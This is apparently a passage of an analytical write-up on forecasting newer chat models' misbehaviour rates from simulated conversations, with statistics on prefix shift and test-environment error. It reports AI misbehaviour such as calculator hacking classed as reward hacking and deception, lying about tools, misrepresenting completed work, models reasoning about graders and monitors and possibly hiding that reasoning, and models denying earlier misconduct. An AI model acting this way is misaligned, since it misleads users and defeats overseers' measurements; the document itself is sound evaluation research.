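| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.2 | +1.1 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.0 | +13.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | +1.3 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 nano | −4.5 | 0.0 |

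Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF showed a significant change at the 95 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about four on each. The Multi-IF score also reflects how well the first model met the early requirements, so part of GPT-5 nano's 13-point gain may be due to Claude Sonnet's earlier replies. CoQA scores only the last answer, and the largest changes there were between four and five points, even though the second model could still see the passage containing the correct answer.

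Khraishi and colleagues note that switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference on CoQA, perhaps because the models share habits. This is encouraging for OpenAI, which usually tests a model on conversations from its immediate predecessor. On Multi-IF, however, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini did clearly better after GPT-5.2's turns. When GPT-5.2 continued the weaker models' conversations, which is the case most like a new release, it did slightly worse, but neither drop was significant at the 95 per cent level. The three models are also different sizes within one product family, not successive releases.

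In most of these examples, the final score moved towards the quality of the model that wrote the history. But some models did better with almost any other model's turns than with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored higher on Multi-IF when any of the other eight models had written the earlier turns. Testing such a model on another model's conversations would overestimate its performance, because the test would leave out the problems caused by its own earlier turns.

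In Huang and colleagues' study, two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, answered better without their own earlier replies in the history. When the history contained logged replies from leading commercial models, they answered better with those replies kept. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants that can listen and speak at the same time, found a comparable gap in timing. All six models it compared were better at telling a finished turn from a pause when given a reference history than when given one they had generated themselves.

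Khraishi and colleagues tried to summarise their results with two numbers per model, one for how its turns affect other models and one for how it responds to other models' turns. Adding the two numbers for a pairing to an overall average accounted for 70 per cent of the variation on CoQA and 74 per cent on Multi-IF. A model's influence on others was fairly consistent between the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but its response to others' turns was not (about 0.2). A candidate that copes well with borrowed histories on one task may therefore do badly on another, so testers can't check one misbehaviour and assume the rest will be similar.

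### Recognising another model's turns

The experiments so far changed the history but did not test whether the model could detect the change. A language model receives a conversation as text, with labels that mark the assistant's turns, and keeps no separate record of which ones it wrote, so it can spot another model's turn only from clues such as style, opinions or formatting.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how well models notice prefills, which are text that a tester inserts as if the model had written it. The researchers generated 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones that each model answered consistently across seven phrasings. They then inserted text that argued for one of the options, sometimes in the model's reasoning and sometimes at the start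 of its answer. In the version closest to deployment simulation, they inserted a complete earlier turn and had the user ask for a final choice.

The experiment measured two outcomes. "Detection" means the model, when asked, correctly denies having written the inserted text. "Resistance" means it abandons the position in that text. When the inserted turn argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it about 9 per cent of the time. In another 28 per cent of cases, it claimed the turn as its own but went back to its usual preference. It never denied writing text it had actually written.

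A candidate can correct an old model's statement without realising that another model made it. Resistance depended heavily on content, and all eight models were much more likely to resist a turn that contradicted their preference than one that agreed with it. Detection depended more on style. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it far more often, but their resistance hardly changed.

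In a deployment simulation, resistance would lead the new model to correct or withdraw things the old model said. After release, these corrections would be rarer if the new model seldom says things that need correcting. Correcting a false claim may also make the new model more careful than usual in the rest of its reply. Both effects would make k negative and move the forecast away from the old model's behaviour.

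Wang and colleagues also tested 14 models on ordinary conversations from two public collections, replacing some of the assistant's turns. They asked each model how likely it was that a given turn had been tampered with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a replaced turn a higher probability than an original one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But when the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

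In deployment simulation, the model also just writes the next reply, so the second result is more relevant. Detection experiments can give the model far stronger hints. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for example, told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50 per cent chance researchers had written the start of its answer, and listed the signs to look for. A model that detects inserted text under those conditions may ignore it in a normal chat.

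Some of the clues that a model didn't write the earlier turns come from the test software. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the software added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages, and its answers changed once the researchers removed the tags. A developer can fix this kind of environment error without changing which model's conversations the test uses.

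Wang and colleagues had models continue transcripts in which the assistant had already begun serious misconduct, acting against the interests of its users or developers. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier turns in 88 per cent of the transcripts. It may have recognised them as another model's work, or it may deny any misconduct attributed to it. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because they had no transcripts in which the model itself had behaved this way.

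If the model recognised that another model had written the earlier turns, it might refuse to continue misconduct in them but still continue misconduct it had started itself. A developer who saw the refusal could wrongly conclude that the model would refuse in both cases. Few conversations in ordinary traffic contain earlier misconduct, so this would barely affect most forecasts, but it matters more for tests built entirely from such conversations.

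### Whether the model suspects a test

Unfamiliar turns could also make a candidate suspect a test and behave better, whether or not the history contains a fault. The effect would then no longer be confined to a few histories, so the limit on a negative k would not be very reassuring, and forecasts could all be too low.

OpenAI's results on test recognition don't show whether models notice when another model wrote the earlier turns. GPT-5.2 classed only about 5 per cent of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, but the simulated ones were continuations of conversations that GPT-5.2 itself had begun.

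The comparison shows that regenerating the last reply adds few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. They found such remarks in 0.018 per cent of real replies and 0.007 per cent of simulated ones. In both this search and the sorting of conversations, a separate process judged the transcript afterwards. The sorting therefore shows whether GPT-5.2 can distinguish the two kinds of conversation when asked, but gives little evidence of whether it detected a test while replying.

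The GPT-5.6 results are more relevant because, in the ChatGPT simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol continued conversations that GPT-5.5 had begun. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI describes the rate of metagaming in its simulations as "vanishingly low", though GPT-5.6 Sol did it much more in some conventional tests, especially impossible coding tasks. If GPT-5.5's turns regularly made GPT-5.6 Sol suspect a test, and it wrote those suspicions down, OpenAI should have found them in this simulation.

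This still doesn't show that the borrowed turns had no effect. Metagaming is about graders and monitors, whereas Wang and colleagues' models often reacted to inserted text without identifying it. GPT-5.6 Sol could notice an odd turn and correct it without thinking about a test. The simulations that OpenAI checked for metagaming also included coding sessions by its own staff. Some of those sessions began with an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose turns would have looked familiar.

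The measurement also depends on the model writing down its suspicions, because GPT-5.4 Thinking looked for metagaming only in the model's written reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, reports a test in which a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model showed metagaming in 54.9 per cent of samples and the released version in 2.7 per cent. Misconduct in the same test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the model had come to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

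Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. That is about 30 per 100,000, more than three times the rate of harassment that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. If metagaming occurred mainly in the conversations where the model would otherwise misbehave, even this low rate would be enough to distort the forecast.

A more direct test would keep the replying model and the software the same and change only which model wrote the earlier turns. Williams and colleagues have already generated suitable replies by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. Comparing the two sets would show whether metagaming is more common when the earlier turns come from GPT-5.2, although the sets also differ in their users and dates.

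## Separating prefix shift from environment error after release

By April 2026, OpenAI had logs of people's conversations with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each conversation in both sets. They also had the replies that GPT-5.4 had originally given its users. Each category therefore has three misbehaviour rates, and the gaps between them show how much of a forecast's error comes from prefix shift and how much from environment error.

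### The three comparisons

| Rates compared | What differs between them | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 | The source of the prefixes | Prefix shift |
| 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4 in production | The software and tools that run the model | Environment error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 and GPT-5.4 in production | Both | Full forecast error |

The second row is the same-model control. GPT-5.4 will word its replies differently the second time, but over hundreds of thousands of conversations the share of bad replies should stay about the same. If the share clearly changes, the cause must be how the test runs the model, because the model and the prefixes are the same.

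The comparison in the first row keeps the model and software fixed and changes only where the prefixes come from. It directly measures the covariance from the earlier formula, though as a ratio instead of a difference. Before release, a developer can't make this comparison and has to rely on less direct checks.

Let F be the forecast (5.4 → 5.2), C the control (5.4 → 5.4) and R the real rate in production. Then

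log(F/R) = log(F/C) + log(C/R)

The first term on the right is prefix shift and the second is environment error. A negative term lowers the forecast and a positive one raises it, so the two errors add when they are in the same direction and partly cancel when they are in opposite directions. Multiplying the two factor errors gives the full error only when both are in the same direction, as these invented rates show.

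| Forecast F | Control C | Real rate R | Prefix shift | Environment error | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 2× too low | 2× too low | 4× too low |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 2× too high | 2× too low | None |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 2× too high | 3× too low | 1.5× too low |

An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the test was sound. If the developer in the second row repaired the environment, and the model then misbehaved twice as often in the test as it does in production, the forecast would rise to 80 and be wrong by a factor of two.

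### What the comparison found for GPT-5.4

Environment error made up most of the largest misses, which Williams and colleagues found somewhat surprising. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of about 21×.

Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two. The last column of the table divides each full error by 2.5 to find the smallest environment error that could have produced it. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

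| Behaviour | Forecast | Real rate | Full error | Smallest possible environment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7× | 8.3× |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 1.4× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 1.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.0× |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | None needed |

The 2.5× limit alone proves a large environment error only for calculator hacking. For the other four categories, the split between prefix shift and environment error depends on the control rates, which the paper plots for each category.

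All five forecasts were too low, and so were the next four in order of size. That pattern fits a fault affecting the whole test better than it fits prefix shift, which should raise some forecasts and lower others. Williams and colleagues describe a fixed bias in their pipeline that matters most where the real rate barely changed from one model to the next.

OpenAI suspects that the main cause was the sampling pipeline, the software that feeds a conversation to the model and collects its reply. The test used a different pipeline from production, which OpenAI has since fixed. It calls the result "good news" because it expects improving the environment to be easier than reducing prefix shift.

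That is probably right for the sampling software, but less so for tools that depend on the outside world. If a user asked in January for the latest mortgage rates and the test runs in April, a live web search returns April's rates. Rebuilding the web as it stood in January is much harder than switching to the production software.

The team's revisions give some idea of how far changes to the test can move a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains the team's March forecasts, from before it made the simulation more realistic. The March forecast for disallowed sexual content was 47 per 100,000 turns. The revised forecast was 92.1, and the real rate was 110.2. For help with violent wrongdoing, the forecast fell from 22.9 to 15.9, which matched the real rate.

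The revised forecast was closer to the real rate in eight of the 11 categories of disallowed or sensitive content and further away in three. For harassment, one of those three, the forecast fell from 46.6 to 36.5, while the real rate was 63.4. Errors that had been cancelling each other out could explain this, but a difference of that size could also be chance.

The environment does not explain all of the revisions, however. Between the system card and the paper, the sexual content rate for GPT-5.2's own logged replies also rose, from about 60 to 88.7 per 100,000. Those replies involve no simulation, so the sample or the grading must have changed too. This 1.5-fold rise could account for much of the near doubling in the forecast.

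### Calculator hacking

When a model presents arithmetic as a web search, the answer may well be correct, but the user could believe it comes from a source. OpenAI lists this behaviour in its system card as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and counts it as a form of deception. It also classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing what the task was meant to require.

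GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was off by a factor of 20.7, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

The 2.5× limit gives a rough estimate of how much of this the environment caused. If prefix shift changed the rate by at most 2.5× in either direction, the control rate was between 0.7 and 4.3 per 100,000. The environment error is the real rate of 35.2 divided by the control rate, so it was between 8× and 52×. The lower end applies if prefix shift also made the forecast too low, and the upper end if it made the forecast too high and hid part of the environment error. This range is calculated from the published figures, and Williams and colleagues do not report it.

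An environment error is plausible here because the behaviour is a particular use of one tool, the browser. If the test presented the browser differently, or the browser responded differently, GPT-5.4 might have had less reason to use it for arithmetic. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to the environment, but they don't trace it to a specific fault in the browser or the software.

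A forecast can be accurate even when the behaviour depends on tools. For lying about tools, the simulation predicted 198.2 per 100,000 and the real rate was 206.8, an error of 1.04×. The environment may have been realistic enough for that behaviour. But if prefix shift raised the forecast by as much as 2.5×, an environment error that lowered it by 2.6× would produce the same close match. The control rate is needed to tell which explanation is correct.

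Errors this large also make it harder for a developer to trust other forecasts. If a simulation known to be occasionally wrong by a factor of 20 predicts a sharp rise in some behaviour, the rise might be real or might come from the test software. OpenAI gives this as a reason why even a few large errors make the method less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

### How large a gap chance can produce

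Even two perfect simulations of the same model would give slightly different rates, because each one samples a limited number of rare events. A count of K rare events typically varies by about √K from one sample to the next, which is 1/√K as a fraction of the count. The logarithm of the count therefore has a variance of about 1/K. For two independent samples with K₁ and K₂ events, the variances add:

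Var[log(r₁/r₂)] ≈ 1/K₁ + 1/K₂

The precision of the comparison depends on the number of bad replies, not the total number of replies. If each run contains 20 bad replies, the log of the ratio between the two runs' bad-reply rates has a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. One time in ten, chance alone will make the rates differ by a factor of more than 1.7, which is 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.52 on the log scale.

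| Events in each run | Rate per 100,000 if each run has 200,000 replies | Ratio that chance exceeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8× |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7× |
| 50 | 25 | 1.4× |
| 200 | 100 | 1.2× |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 plots limits of this kind as a funnel, wide for rare behaviours and narrow for common ones. Chance could plausibly explain the gaps plotted inside the funnel.

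Chance can't explain the 20.7× miss on calculator hacking. If the simulation covered 200,000 replies, about the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three events. The production sample of 700,000 conversations would contain nearly 250. By the formula, chance would produce a ratio above 2.6× one time in ten. The same calculation gives a limit of about 3× for extremism, so its 3.5× miss is just outside the range chance might produce. For emotional reliance the limit is 1.5×, so most of the 3× error must be real.

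The 2.5× figure for prefix shift needs the same check because it is the largest of 20 ratios. Even if the prefixes had not changed, about two of the 20 would exceed their limits by chance. A 2.5× gap could be mostly noise in a rare category such as extremism, but nearly all of it would be real in a common one such as fabricated facts, where the simulation should contain around 250 events. Noise can also make a shift look smaller, so the true maximum could be higher or lower than 2.5×.

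The formula assumes that events are independent. If one user repeatedly prompts the same kind of bad reply, the events cluster and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The uncertainty is smaller if the control uses the same conversations that supply the production rate, because the two samples then share some of their random variation.

To recognise a 1.5× gap by this standard, a tester needs about 33 events in each run, which requires a very large sample when the behaviour is rare. If it occurs 5 times in 100,000 turns, the tester needs about 660,000 replies per run, more than three times the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study.

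### What the measured prefix shift includes

The first comparison counts every difference between the two sets of prefixes as prefix shift. That includes differences in the time of year, the users and their tasks, and the system prompts, as well as in the model that wrote the assistant's turns.

A developer deciding whether to trust a forecast needs to know the combined effect, but that effect doesn't isolate how the old model's words change the new model's behaviour. The 2.5× figure isn't a firm upper limit on their influence, because other changes can offset it. If the old model's turns doubled a rate and the change of season halved it, the comparison would show no prefix shift.

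One way to separate the causes is to repeat the first comparison using only one-message prefixes, which contain no turns from the old model. If the gap is much larger among longer prefixes, the old model's turns are a likely reason. Another possible reason is that people who hold long conversations want different things from those who ask one question.

The estimate of prefix shift also depends on the test environment. Both 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 ran in the same imperfect test software. If that software reduced a misbehaviour by the same factor everywhere, the reduction would cancel out of the ratio, but if it reduced the misbehaviour only in certain contexts, the ratio would be wrong.

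Suppose that 1 per cent of the old prefixes and 3 per cent of the new ones tend to elicit calculator hacking. In production, the model does it in 3,000 of every 100,000 replies to these prefixes and in 5 of every 100,000 replies to any others. The overall rate per 100,000 replies is then about 35 on the old prefixes and 95 on the new ones, so the true prefix shift is 2.7×. Now suppose that a fault in the test browser cuts the higher rate from 3,000 to 100 and leaves the lower rate at 5. The simulated overall rates are then about 6 and 8, and the measured shift is only 1.3×. Repairing the browser would raise the measured shift to 2.7×.

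These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in the claim that a perfect environment would leave only a 2.5× error. The claim assumes that prefix shift would be the same in a perfect environment as in the flawed one. This assumption is least certain for behaviours like calculator hacking, where the environment was worst.

Environment error also combines several effects. OpenAI notes that its simulations test the model without the other safeguards in ChatGPT, so it expected lower rates of disallowed content in production. If those safeguards affect the production figures, the control comparison counts their effect as environment error. But the safeguards can't explain the main misses, because eight of the 11 real rates for disallowed or sensitive content were higher than forecast. OpenAI also revises models after launch. If the control ran on a later version than the one users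 had been talking to, part of the gap would come from the change in the model.

### The conflicting rates for GPT-5.2

The 2.5× figure comes from a single release, and prefix shift may have been larger for GPT-5.2, judging by other numbers in the same paper. To test whether simulations predict the direction of change, Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for the old and new models at each release. GPT-5.2 therefore appears twice, first as the replacement for GPT-5.1 and then as the model GPT-5.4 replaced, and its two simulated rates often differ. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

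| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 simulated as the new model | GPT-5.2 simulated as the old model | Ratio | GPT-5.2 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 4.8× | 5.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 4.2× | 24.9 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 2.7× | 88.7 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 1.9× | 17.8 |
| Violence | 5.6 | 9.5 | 1.7× | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 1.3× | 56.0 |

The remaining three categories differ by 1.6× or less.

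The original table doesn't label which prefixes produced each rate. Its figures for GPT-5.4 as the new model match the 5.4 → 5.2 forecasts elsewhere in the paper, so by analogy the first column above should be 5.2 → 5.1. The second is probably 5.2 → 5.2, since OpenAI usually predicts a change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that faults common to both cancel out. The paper's chart of GPT-5.2 results includes both, so the team ran both simulations.

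If this reading is right and the test software was the same both times, the ratios measure prefix shift, and three of them are above 2.5×. Chance could account for much of the self-harm gap, because one of the runs had only about two such events, assuming 200,000 replies in each run. The other two gaps are too large for chance to explain much of them. By the noise formula, chance would produce a ratio above 1.7× for violent wrongdoing, or above 1.25× for sexual content, only one time in ten.

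The finding for GPT-5.4 would then be reversed for these two behaviours. GPT-5.2's rates as the old model differ from its production rates by only 1.05× for violent wrongdoing and 1.13× for sexual content, which implies little environment error. Yet the forecasts made from GPT-5.1's conversations were too low by 4.0× and 2.3× respectively, and nearly all of that error would be prefix shift.

OpenAI may instead have changed the test between the two runs, which would make the gaps at least partly environment error. The April revision makes this plausible for sexual content, where the forecast for GPT-5.4 roughly doubled although the prefixes still came from GPT-5.2. This explanation fits violent wrongdoing less well, because the revision lowered GPT-5.4's forecast there by a factor of 1.4, while GPT-5.2's simulated rate is four times higher in the second column than in the first. A different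 change to the software or the graders could still have caused that increase.

GPT-5.1 also appears twice, and its figures agree better. The largest gap is for sexual content involving minors, at 4.6 and 12.6 per 100,000 (2.7×), and no other gap exceeds 1.9×. Moving from one model's prefixes to the next therefore doesn't regularly produce large gaps, which is some evidence that something unusual happened with GPT-5.2, either in its traffic or in the test.

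OpenAI could settle the question by rerunning 5.2 → 5.1 and 5.2 → 5.2 with the same software version and graders. By the time it published the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had already changed the simulation software so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's real rates.

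## Checks that can be made before release

Williams and colleagues could separate prefix shift from environment error only after people had used GPT-5.4, too late to inform a decision about whether to launch. Before release, a developer has only the forecast and its records of the old model. The table lists the relevant rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed GPT-5.5 in July 2026.

| Rate | What the developer needs to measure it | Available before release |
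|---|---|---|
| 5.6 Sol → 5.5 | GPT-5.5's conversations and the new model | Yes |
| 5.5 → 5.5 | GPT-5.5's conversations and the old model | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 in production | GPT-5.5's logged replies | Yes |
| 5.6 Sol → 5.6 Sol | People's conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in production | GPT-5.6 Sol's logged replies | No |

The developer can test the software by comparing the 5.5 → 5.5 rate with GPT-5.5's production rate. To predict how much a misbehaviour will rise or fall, the developer can compare the 5.6 Sol → 5.5 rate with the 5.5 → 5.5 rate. No pair of the available rates isolates the prefix shift for the new model, so the developer has to guess its size from earlier releases.

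### The same-model control on the old model

For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer conversations from its own users again and compared the results with the logged replies. The median factor error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. The larger errors for disallowed content were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance, and OpenAI intends to use them to improve the software.

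An earlier control had worse results. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates with its real ones, found "sometimes significant biases", and called the method experimental.

The median error can be low even when the error in one category is very large. The forecasts in Williams and colleagues' study also had a median error of about 1.5×, but the forecast for calculator hacking was off by 20.7×. A developer therefore needs the control result for each behaviour it cares about.

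The control also tests the software only with the old model. If GPT-5.6 Sol uses the browser in a way GPT-5.5 never did, a fault in the simulated browser could distort the new model's rate without affecting the control. A bad control result is therefore more informative than a good one, because software that can't reproduce GPT-5.5's known rate is unlikely to predict GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### The funnel plot

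OpenAI uses a funnel plot to judge which control errors could be due to chance. Each behaviour is a point with height log₂(r_sim / r_prod), where r_sim is the simulated rate and r_prod is the production rate. A point sits at +1 if the simulated rate is twice the production rate and at −1 if it is half, so the plot shows whether the simulated rate is too high or too low, which the factor error does not.

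The horizontal position is what OpenAI calls the effective positive count:

k_eff = 1 / (1/k_sim + 1/k_prod)

Here k_sim and k_prod are the numbers of flagged replies in the simulation and in production. The edges of the funnel plot the noise formula from the GPT-5.4 comparison, ±1.645 / (ln 2 × √k_eff). If the simulation were perfect, about 90% of the points would fall between the edges.

With 20 flagged replies in the simulation and 200 in production, k_eff is 18 and the edges are at a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.7 for 20 on each side. The effective count is always lower than the smaller of the two counts, so a developer with plenty of production logs gains little from adding more and has to simulate more replies instead.

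There may be a real fault even when a point falls inside the funnel. At an effective count of 5, the funnel's edges are at a factor of 2.1, so a fault that halved the rate would go unnoticed about half the time.

Points outside the funnel need careful interpretation too, because even a perfect simulation would produce so large a gap 10 per cent of the time. The test doesn't establish that such a point has "less than 10% chance of being due to noise", as OpenAI's caption states. If the software reproduces 18 behaviours perfectly and gets two badly wrong, about four points will fall outside the funnel, and roughly half of them will be noise.

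The simulated and logged replies continue the same conversations, which should make them more alike than two independent samples. The funnel doesn't account for this pairing, so it may be too wide. OpenAI tried intervals that do account for it, and the funnel's edges barely changed.

### Comparing one simulation with another

OpenAI predicts a change by comparing the two models' simulated rates, so that errors common to both cancel. Whether these errors cancel depends on the following terms, where X is the new model, Y is the old one, and r(X) and r(Y) are their real rates in production.

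- e(X) = r(X → X) / r(X), the factor by which the test environment changes the new model's rate
- e(Y) = r(Y → Y) / r(Y), the same factor for the old model
- S = r(X → Y) / r(X → X), the factor by which prefix shift changes the new model's simulated rate

It follows that r(X → Y) = r(X) × e(X) × S, and that r(Y → Y) = r(Y) × e(Y). Dividing one by the other gives

r(X → Y) / r(Y → Y) = [r(X) / r(Y)] × [e(X) / e(Y)] × S

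The developer wants the ratio r(X) / r(Y). Environment error cancels if e(X) equals e(Y), however large both are, but prefix shift remains because only the old model is answering conversations it helped to write.

In the invented examples below, the old model actually lies about its tools in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and the test software halves that rate to 20.

| Case | New model's real rate | e(X) | S | New model's simulated rate | Real change | Apparent change |
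|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal environment errors, no prefix shift | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | None | None |
| The software suppresses the new model's lies less | 40 | 0.75 | 1 | 30 | None | Up 50% |
| The old conversations invite more lies | 40 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30 | None | Up 50% |
| The old conversations invite fewer lies | 60 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 20 | Up 50% | None |

The false rise in the third case could happen if the old chatbot offered to look things up more often than the new one will, since each time a user accepts an offer, the new chatbot has a chance to claim that it searched.

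In practice, the test environment can also cause errors that affect models unequally. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in simulation, but OpenAI thought the software that removes personal details from conversations might have caused false positives and affected the two models differently.

The comparison shows how the two models differ when they receive the same messages, which is useful to researchers studying the models, and prefix shift does not affect that result. But users will use the new model in conversations it has helped to shape, so the change they see will include its effect on those conversations.

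### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

On average, OpenAI predicted about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Four individual changes passed its test for statistical significance.

| Behaviour | Predicted change from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | Up 40%, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 turns |
| Disallowed replies on mental health | Down about 40%, from about 30 to 20 per 100,000 turns |
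| Misrepresenting completed work | Down about 30% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Down 10% |

(The mental health rates are rounded, which is why they suggest a fall of only a third.)

OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of flagged replies as given and calculates how often a random split between the two models would be at least as uneven as the real one. OpenAI counted a change as significant if that probability was below 10 per cent. It did not correct for testing many behaviours at once, so with 20 behaviours and no real changes, up to two would be expected to appear significant.

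Four passes suggest that at least some of the differences are more than noise, but they don't show which ones. If each simulation had 200,000 replies, the sexual content figures would mean about 100 flagged replies from GPT-5.5 and 140 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 100, which would not meet the threshold of one in 200 set by a strict correction for 20 behaviours.

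Fisher's test also accounts only for chance, not for errors from the environment or prefix shift. Modest errors of these two kinds could together produce a 40 per cent rise with no real change, for example if the environment inflated GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 1.2× relative to GPT-5.5's and prefix shift inflated it by another 1.17×. Sampling more replies would not remove this false rise and would make it look more certain.

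The simulation contained no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. This alone is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it, because the simulation for GPT-5.4 almost missed the same behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if calculator hacking by GPT-5.5 still occurred in production and the control reproduced it at the right rate, since that would show the test can detect it.

### How earlier comparisons turned out

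Williams and colleagues checked predictions of this kind for nine categories of disallowed content at three releases, or 27 cases. Predictions from the simulations had the correct direction of change in 20 of the 27, and in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Predictions from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult cases from real traffic, were correct in 16 of the 27 and 7 of the 13.

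Before release, though, a developer sees only the simulated changes and doesn't know which real changes will be large. In the published figures, the simulated change was at least 1.5× in 12 cases, and its direction was correct in 10 of them. The real change was larger than predicted in five of the 12, and smaller or in the opposite direction in seven. A large predicted change is therefore good evidence of the real change's direction but weak evidence of its size.

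The simulations' predictions were worst for sexual content. They predicted a rise for GPT-5.1 and falls for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the real rate moved the other way each time. Three misses could be chance, but they are a reason to put less weight on the predicted 40 per cent rise for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Challenging Prompts results don't support that prediction either, since GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed sexual content in 94.8 per cent of those cases, compared with 94.4 per cent for GPT-5.5.

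A developer can also turn a predicted change into a predicted rate by multiplying it by the old model's production rate. This corrects for environment error if the error is the same for both models. Applied to the 27 cases, the correction brings the forecast closer to the real rate in only about half. (This calculation uses the published rates and assumes, as before, that the old model's simulated rate comes from its own conversations.)

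The correction worked best for harassment, which the simulations underestimated at every release.

| Harassment per 100,000 turns | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |

The correction did badly for rare behaviours because it combines three noisy rates rather than using one. GPT-5's rate for extremism was 0.7 per 100,000 in simulation and 0.1 in production, a difference of a few replies at most. Correcting for that difference changes the GPT-5.1 forecast from 1.5× too low to about 10× too low. Developers should probably apply the correction only where the control error lies outside the funnel, and preferably where the error has recurred across several models.

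GPT-5.5 is missing from this record because OpenAI changed its simulation software after the April forecasts. For harassment, for example, OpenAI forecast a rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant change from GPT-5.5. Unless the July samples were small, GPT-5.5's simulated rate must have fallen several-fold between the two runs. The April run used GPT-5.4's conversations and the July run used GPT-5.5's, so prefix shift may explain some of the drop, but new software or graders probably caused most of it.

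One remedy would be to rerun 5.5 → 5.4 with the July software and graders and compare the result with GPT-5.5's production rate. This would no longer be a blind forecast, but it would show how well the current method would have predicted that rate. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future cards. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies deployment simulation only to its own staff's coding tasks and does not check the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

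### Learning from the prefix shift at past releases

Rerunning 5.5 → 5.4 would also let a developer measure the prefix shift at the previous release, by comparing the rerun with 5.5 → 5.5. This measurement would use the same software as the new forecast, and the developer could take it as a guide to the shift at the next release.

This assumes that the new model differs from its predecessor about as much as the predecessor differed from the model before it, and that its behaviour depends on the conversation history to a similar degree. It also assumes that users, their tasks and the season change by similar amounts. A new tool or a large jump in ability would violate at least one of these assumptions.

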